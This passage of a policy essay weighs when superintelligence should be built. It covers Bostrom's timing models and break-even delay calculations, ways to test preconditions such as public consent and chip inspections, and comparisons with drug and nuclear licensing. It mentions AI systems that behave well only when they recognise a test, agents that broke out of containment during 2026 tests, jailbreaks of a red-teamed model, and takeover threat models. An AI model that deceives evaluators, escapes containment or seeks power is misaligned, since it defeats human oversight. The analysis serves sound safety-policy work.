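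Bostrom then varies the assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the 8-month wait becomes 2.6 years. The waits get shorter if superintelligence improves the quality of life, and longer if people dislike gambling with the years they already have. Giving extra weight to the worst off favours speed, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch. Someone who thinks 70 years is enough for anyone would wait longer. Bostrom replies that extra years seem unattractive in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

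One of his assumptions exaggerates how many people would die during a delay. He assumes that 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting, because the average person has 40 years left. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. The rate is lower because most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. With a rate of 0.75%, the 8-month wait in the table becomes about 11 years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate would rise as today's population aged.

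### When a year's delay is worth it

The lower death rate allows a simpler calculation. Suppose that only living people count, and that superintelligence would save everyone who would otherwise die. During a year's delay, 0.75% of living people would die. A catastrophe would kill everyone, so the delay saves lives overall if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The exact threshold is slightly lower, because some of those who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If the risk starts at 20%, a cut of about 0.6 points is enough.

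By this test, some preconditions are worth waiting for even if future generations count for nothing. Suppose it took five years to negotiate a treaty that would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. About 3.7% of people would die during those years, but the share who could expect to survive both the wait and the launch would rise from 80% to 87%. If the treaty instead cut the risk from 2% to 1%, that share would fall from 98% to 95%, so waiting would be a mistake. Bess's plan to wait for a system of global governance that matures around 2150 fails the test at any level of risk, because almost everyone alive today would be dead by then.

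Different views about who matters, and about what superintelligence can do, change the break-even point:

| Assumption | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Only living people count, and superintelligence would save them | About 0.75 points |
| Only living people count, and it has a one-in-three chance of saving them | About 0.25 points |
| Future generations count, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance each year of ending humanity | About 0.1 points |

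If future generations count equally and could vastly outnumber the living, a year of ordinary deaths is a tiny part of what is at stake. Delay is still dangerous, because humanity might destroy itself in some other way before superintelligence could prevent it. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs this danger against the risk of launching superintelligence. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and other dangers add 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 29 years. If the other dangers were five times as great, the best wait would be 14 years, when the launch risk would be about 4.5%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also noted that people who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk.

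Counting future generations does not always favour waiting. Bostrom worries that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. If each year of delay carried a 1% chance of a permanent ban, and losing superintelligence forever were as bad as extinction, the break-even point would rise to about 1.1 points, higher than if we count only people alive today.

Doubts about the benefits of superintelligence usually favour waiting. Its cures might still need years of clinical trials, or its owners might not share them. Weaker AI might also find many of the cures first. Bostrom accepts that if people became confident of a treatment that would soon slow ageing by 90%, it might make sense to delay superintelligence by 50 years. He does not estimate how likely such a treatment is, although it could change his answer more than most of the factors he varies. If a halt allowed narrow medical AI to continue,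 as MIRI's draft treaty allows other narrow uses, fewer people would die because of the delay than his main model implies.

Death is also the only catastrophe in the models. If a dictator used superintelligence to rule healthy subjects for 1,400 years, the outcome would count as a complete success in the simple version. One could correct this by giving life under a dictator a lower value. Waiting would then be worth more if it gave societies time to prevent such a takeover, and less if the world's governments became more authoritarian in the meantime.

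In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström classes Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's claims are more limited. When he posted the paper on a forum, he explained that he had set aside an analysis aimed at minimising the risk to humanity's future, and that other factors would matter to an overall judgement. The paper also says that its models do not by themselves support any particular policy. Its best point, which survives most of the objections, is that anyone who proposes a delay should say how much safer it would make people and count those who would die during it.

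### Saving the pause for the end

In many versions of Bostrom's model, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with safety work. Bostrom therefore expects very fast safety progress for weeks or months, slower progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that.

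He also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. A system with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone would pass such a test four times out of five, so a single pass would mean little. A series of tests is more useful because developers can launch sooner after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. They lose that benefit if competition forces them to launch regardless of the results.

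Pausing too early has its own dangers. People might decide the pause was pointless and refuse another when they needed it. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance suddenly when it ended, although the MIRI draft tries to prevent this by limiting chips and research as well. Bostrom is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer spends its own lead on safety, since this needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts today's lead at a few months, much shorter than many of the waits he finds best. He thinks that if American and Chinese projects were level, the two governments might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that the main data centres were idle.

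The plan depends on a safe interval between developing AGI and deploying it. Bostrom admits that the change may be gradual, with no single launch. Developers already use unreleased models for their own research, and the agents that broke into outside organisations in 2026 did so during tests. A more capable system might escape in the same way while researchers were still trying to make it safe. Governments and companies would need working containment, inspectors and the authority to order a halt before the interval began, so they would have to put these in place during the fast approach to AGI that Bostrom recommends.

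## Whether the preconditions can be tested

Somebody has to decide when societies are ready enough, whether they prepare before superintelligence or during the approach to it. Existing proposals offer little help with that decision. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty caps legal training runs at 10²⁴ operations, but the suggested conditions for lifting the ban include "strong misuse and proliferation controls", with no definition of "strong". In its statement, the Future of Life Institute asks for "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" but names nobody to measure either.

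A test needs something to observe, a threshold, someone to do the measuring, and a result that counts as failure. Tests of the four preconditions might look like this, though governments would have to negotiate the numbers:

| Precondition | What to observe | Threshold | Who measures | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public consent | Support for building superintelligence, before and after people hear both sides | 60% in each of three rounds of polling | Pollsters whom neither developers nor campaigners pay | Any result below 60% |
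| Capable institutions | Surprise drills in which a regulator orders a company to halt a large training run | The run stops within an hour, 20 times out of 20 | Inspectors inside the data centre | One late or refused halt |
| Agreement between rivals | AI chips that inspectors cannot account for | At most 1,000 H100s or their equivalent per country | Each rival, and a joint agency | More missing chips, or a refused inspection |
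| Less drive to dominate | What leading states do when breaking a promise would put them ahead | No breach in ten years | A panel that the rivals appoint together | One breach |

Small changes to a threshold can make a test useless. If inspectors tolerated 1% of chips going missing, a country with five million H100s could hide 50,000. Running at half their peak speed, those chips could reach the draft treaty's training limit in about 11 hours. A thousand chips would need about three weeks to reach the limit, and more than six years to go a hundred times beyond it.

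Twenty perfect drills would not prove that a regulator is reliable, because one that failed one time in ten would still pass all 20 about 12% of the time. It would take about 300 perfect drills to rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. The last row is the weakest, since a state might keep its promises for ten years only because it feared getting caught.

### Turning "strong public buy-in" into a rule

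In a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, one signatory of the statement calls this condition "widespread public consent". Superintelligence could have support in many places, as "widespread" suggests, without the large majority that "strong" suggests, or the reverse.

Suppose the rule requires 60% of people to consent, since a bare majority could disappear within months and a society might be unable to undo its decision. The rule must also specify how to count people who are unsure. In the 2025 Bryson Gillette poll, about half of American adults accepted superhuman AI on some terms, so the United States would pass only if the 16% who gave ambiguous answers also counted as consenting.

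A single poll with a 60% threshold is too easy to pass by luck. If true support for building superintelligence is 58%, a poll of 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of finding 60% or more. A government that could repeat the poll until it passed would have a 65% chance of passing within ten tries. If it had to pass three scheduled polls in a row, its chance would fall to about 0.1%. But this stricter rule would sometimes block genuine consent. If true support were 62%, all three polls would reach 60% only about 74% of the time.

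People also need to understand what they are agreeing to. In each round, a second random sample could read the best arguments on both sides before answering, as in the University of Maryland's survey on autonomous weapons. Both samples would have to reach 60%. If support collapsed once people had read the arguments, the ordinary poll would have measured only first impressions. Supporters and opponents of superintelligence should agree on the wording beforehand and keep it the same in every round.

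The hardest choice is which countries to include. About 59% of people live in Asia. If 75% of them approved and only 40% of everyone else did, the world average would be about 61%, even though most people outside Asia did not approve. The rule could therefore require 60% approval in every country able to build superintelligence and at least 50% in every region. But people in an authoritarian country may not feel free to tell a pollster they oppose government policy, and the government might forbid the question. Counting a missing result as failure would let one such government block superintelligence everywhere, while ignoring it might leave China's 1.4 billion people without a say.

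With six months between rounds, the process would take a year. Pollsters would need to start by March 2027 to get an answer by March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have its automated AI researcher.

### Measuring "broad scientific consensus"

Surveys already give a rough measure of what researchers think. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. If consensus meant that nine in ten researchers put that chance below 1%, the field would have fallen well short of it.

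Many AI researchers do not specialise in safety, and some work for companies that want to proceed, so a survey should report those groups separately. Expert panels could provide a second measure. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), with advisers from 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU. The UN also has its own scientific panel, which published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) in July. Either panel could ask its members each year how likely they think loss of control is, and publish the spread of answers.

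*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists ways to assess the risk of loss of control among its priorities. Agreement about research is easier to reach than agreement about safety, because experts can agree that a question needs more research without agreeing on the answer.

The wording of a consensus rule matters as much as the wording of a poll. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers asking a council of experts how likely a catastrophe would be, with and without limits on AI, over a period such as 25 years. As written, the rule would end the limits if they made catastrophe substantially less likely. Finke presumably meant the reverse, since that is when the limits would be most useful.

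### Why a pass proves less than a failure

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a society is not ready for superintelligence, and that a ready society always passes a certain test. A society that fails is therefore not ready. If it passes, the chance that it is unready falls to about 2% if the test catches 90% of unready societies, but only to 15% if it catches 30%. Passing five of the weaker tests would lower the chance to about 4% if their errors were independent, but it would stay near 15% if they all missed the same unready societies.

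Tests of readiness for superintelligence may well miss the most dangerous conditions, because nobody can rehearse them. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, compares the problem to launching a space probe that engineers can never reach again. He recounts how engineers sent new battery software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars in 1982 and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. They never regained contact, so they could not correct the mistake. NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel vapour had probably built up during 11 months in space, in conditions that tests on Earth could not fully reproduce.

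In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the decisive moment more precisely as the point when an AI system first becomes able to take over the world if it tries. From then on, people's safety depends on what the system chooses to do, and they may not know that the moment has come. But people can learn from smaller failures beforehand, and they sometimes succeed at the first attempt. Astronauts landed on the Moon on their first try, two months after the crew of Apollo 10 had rehearsed almost everything except the landing.

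Yudkowsky accepts that rehearsals help. Several readers of his post pointed out that he and his critics disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still apply to a superintelligence. One reason for pessimism is that a capable system might behave well only because it recognised the test. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, think tests are unlikely to expose dangerous tendencies in systems that plan much better than people, so they would forbid developers to build such systems. More realistic tests are also risky. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) explains that testers may have to give a system the opportunity to escape to find out whether it would. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, warns that such a test could do irreversible harm.

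Even today's systems can pass a demanding test and then fail a broader one. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours. None of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions, but when the system's makers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. In the theoretical model in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), catastrophe remains possible under a wide class of alignment tests, although the model cannot show how likely it is.

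Carlsmith suggests trying to avoid a single decisive test. If power stayed widely spread, no one AI system could take over, and people could correct its failures, learn from them and try again. Preventing a takeover would be harder if many systems cooperated, or if they all sought power separately at about the same time.

### When people aim at the measure

Once a measure decides whether a huge industry may proceed, people will try to influence it. Finke expects this both from companies and from people who want the limits to stay. Companies would work to satisfy the wording of a condition, whatever its purpose. They could advertise heavily before a poll, for example, or keep staff on standby whenever they expected a drill. If the condition were a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause one.

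The EU offers a real example of a numerical threshold. National parliaments have eight weeks to object that a proposed EU law deals with something better left to member states. If the objections carry a third of the available votes, the European Commission must reconsider. Rost writes that objections from twelve parliaments crossed the threshold for the first time in 2012. Scholars he cites found that many of the parliaments had objected to the law's merits rather than to the EU's role. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but gave lack of political support as its reason.

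Random timing and several different measures would make manipulation harder, but Finke gives no condition high grades for both accuracy and ease of verification. A fixed date is easy to verify but only loosely related to danger. Progress in safety research and in society's defences is a better guide, but governments would find it harder to agree on whether it had happened.

### Conditions with no threshold, and what "necessary" means

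Critics of the statement fear that its conditions could block superintelligence forever. Without a threshold, the conditions could just as easily be abused the other way: a government that wanted to race could declare public buy-in "strong" after one good poll. Finke surveyed major treaties on arms, climate and the ozone layer and found none that specified what would have to be achieved for the treaty to end.

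Finke would therefore give a new organisation five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limits on AI. If governments could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The deadline would prevent a permanent ban by neglect, but a government that wanted to race could reject every proposal so that the agreement would end. If the limits continued by default, a government that wanted a permanent ban could reject every proposal to keep them in place.

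Even a precise condition may be unnecessary. Calling a treaty necessary for safety means claiming that superintelligence built without one would almost certainly end badly. Nobody has built superintelligence, so the evidence has to come from other technologies, and there is little of it. The United States built the atomic bomb without public consent or an agreement with its rivals, and the world has so far avoided nuclear war. This is some evidence against both conditions, but it is weaker if the world avoided war partly by luck. Finke cites President Kennedy's reported estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. The historical record is also biased, because nobody would have survived to record a disaster that killed everyone.

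Consent may also be morally necessary, as Häggström argues. A historical success without consent could not refute that view, because the view is not about what causes success.

### One attempt to state necessary conditions

In April 2026, Rost published six conditions for giving a superintelligent system a limited role in government, and treated failure on any one as enough to reject the idea. His doubts about whether people could hold such a system to account turn on "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. He tried out each condition on an existing institution before applying it to superintelligence:

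| Condition | Existing example | Rost's finding for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: people can assess the reasons for its decisions | A proprietary algorithm that advised American judges on sentencing | Fails, because people may be unable to follow its reasoning |
| Accountability: it must answer for its actions and face penalties | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators, who had six-month terms | Depends on technical progress |
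| Non-domination: people can check its power over them | The European Commission | Fails, because its superior ability gives it unchecked power |
| Subsidiarity: it does only what lower levels of government cannot | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails, because its role would keep growing, though better design might help |
| Resilience: society can cope if it breaks down | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails if everyone relies on one system, though several could check each other |

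Rost's most useful point is that these safeguards could fail together. Even when a central bank is secretive, legislators can question its governor and refuse to reappoint him because they can see whether inflation is under control. With a system far more capable than its overseers, explanations, penalties and challenges all depend on people being able to judge its work. If people lost that ability, they would lose all three safeguards. A capable system could also influence the measures people use to judge it.

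Rost illustrates each of his six conditions with a different institution and never scores one institution on all six, so he has not shown that the conditions normally fail independently. He also admits that existing institutions do not fully meet all six, which makes the conditions look more like ideals than necessary conditions. He sets no thresholds, so nobody could say, for example, how much power to challenge a decision is enough.

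Rost anticipates the objection that his result is circular, since he assumes a system beyond human understanding and then finds that people cannot understand it. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results when judged by the same conditions. This shows that not everything fails under his framework, but his verdict on legitimacy still depends on the assumption. He concedes that if people could follow the system's reasoning with better tools, the problem would become technical. Researchers can begin to test the assumption by planting errors in the decisions of increasingly capable AI systems and measuring how often people find them.

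### How medicine and nuclear power handle the same problem

Regulators approve drugs and reactors without proof that they are safe. According to *Step 3*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, companies first test a new drug on 20 to 100 people, then on up to several hundred, then on 300 to 3,000. About 70% of drugs pass the first stage, 33% the second and 25 to 30% the third, so 6 or 7% get through all three. Even a trial of 3,000 people would probably miss a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. Regulators therefore keep monitoring a drug after approval and can withdraw it.

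Nuclear licensing is closer to what advocates of preconditions need. The licence for the Vogtle 3 reactor in Georgia listed the acceptance criteria in advance. By law, these had to be "necessary and sufficient" to give reasonable assurance that the plant would be built and operated properly, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc.; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2022). The plant had to meet 398 requirements before loading fuel, according to Southern Company's *Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) finding marks a critical step* (2022). The regulator did its own checks and kept inspectors on site for the startup tests, according to its *NRC Authorizes Vogtle Unit 3 Fuel Loading and Operation* (2022).

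A good criterion still fails if the people in charge cannot tell whether they are meeting it. One reader of Yudkowsky's post noted that the manuals at Chernobyl prohibited the conditions in which the reactor exploded. But the control room did not display the value operators needed to watch, and a computer in a separate building had to calculate it.

Several writers want similar approval for AI. Developers build advanced models in much the same stages, so *Certified Safe* (2024) suggests that regulators could put checkpoints between the stages. Under the scheme in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), developers would have to make a safety case before starting development. The British nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that some researchers would also make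 developers show that certain risks stay below a fixed level. However, a safety case cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that it may create a false sense of safety.

A dangerous drug in an early trial harms at most a few dozen volunteers, while a superintelligence could harm far more people. Engineers understand reactors well enough to write down 398 requirements, but nobody has such a list for superintelligence. A superintelligence might also behave better when it is being watched, which drugs and reactors don't do. Finke's plan to raise the limit on training runs in steps would still help, because people could study each new generation of AI before allowing the next. It would work until one step, which might look just like the ones before it, produced a system that people could no longer control.

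### Which preconditions are easiest to test

Agreement between rivals is the easiest of the four preconditions to test. Chips and data centres are physical objects, a treaty can set numerical limits, and each side has a strong reason to look for the other's violations. Inspectors might miss a secret project, but they would know what to look for.

Public consent comes second. Pollsters know how to draw a sample and repeat a question, and they would easily recognise a clear refusal. A favourable result is harder to interpret, because it depends on the question's wording, what people have heard, and whether they feel free to answer.

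Institutions are even harder to test. Drills and audits can expose particular weaknesses, as the escapes of 2026 did, but no drill can include an opponent cleverer than everyone who designed it. Gandhi and colleagues had no standard for how much resilience is enough, even against human attackers.

A change in values is the hardest precondition to test. While inspectors are watching, a government that has lost interest in dominance behaves just like one that is waiting for its chance. Their behaviour would differ only when a government could take a lasting lead without fear of punishment, and by then it would be too late to correct a misjudgement.
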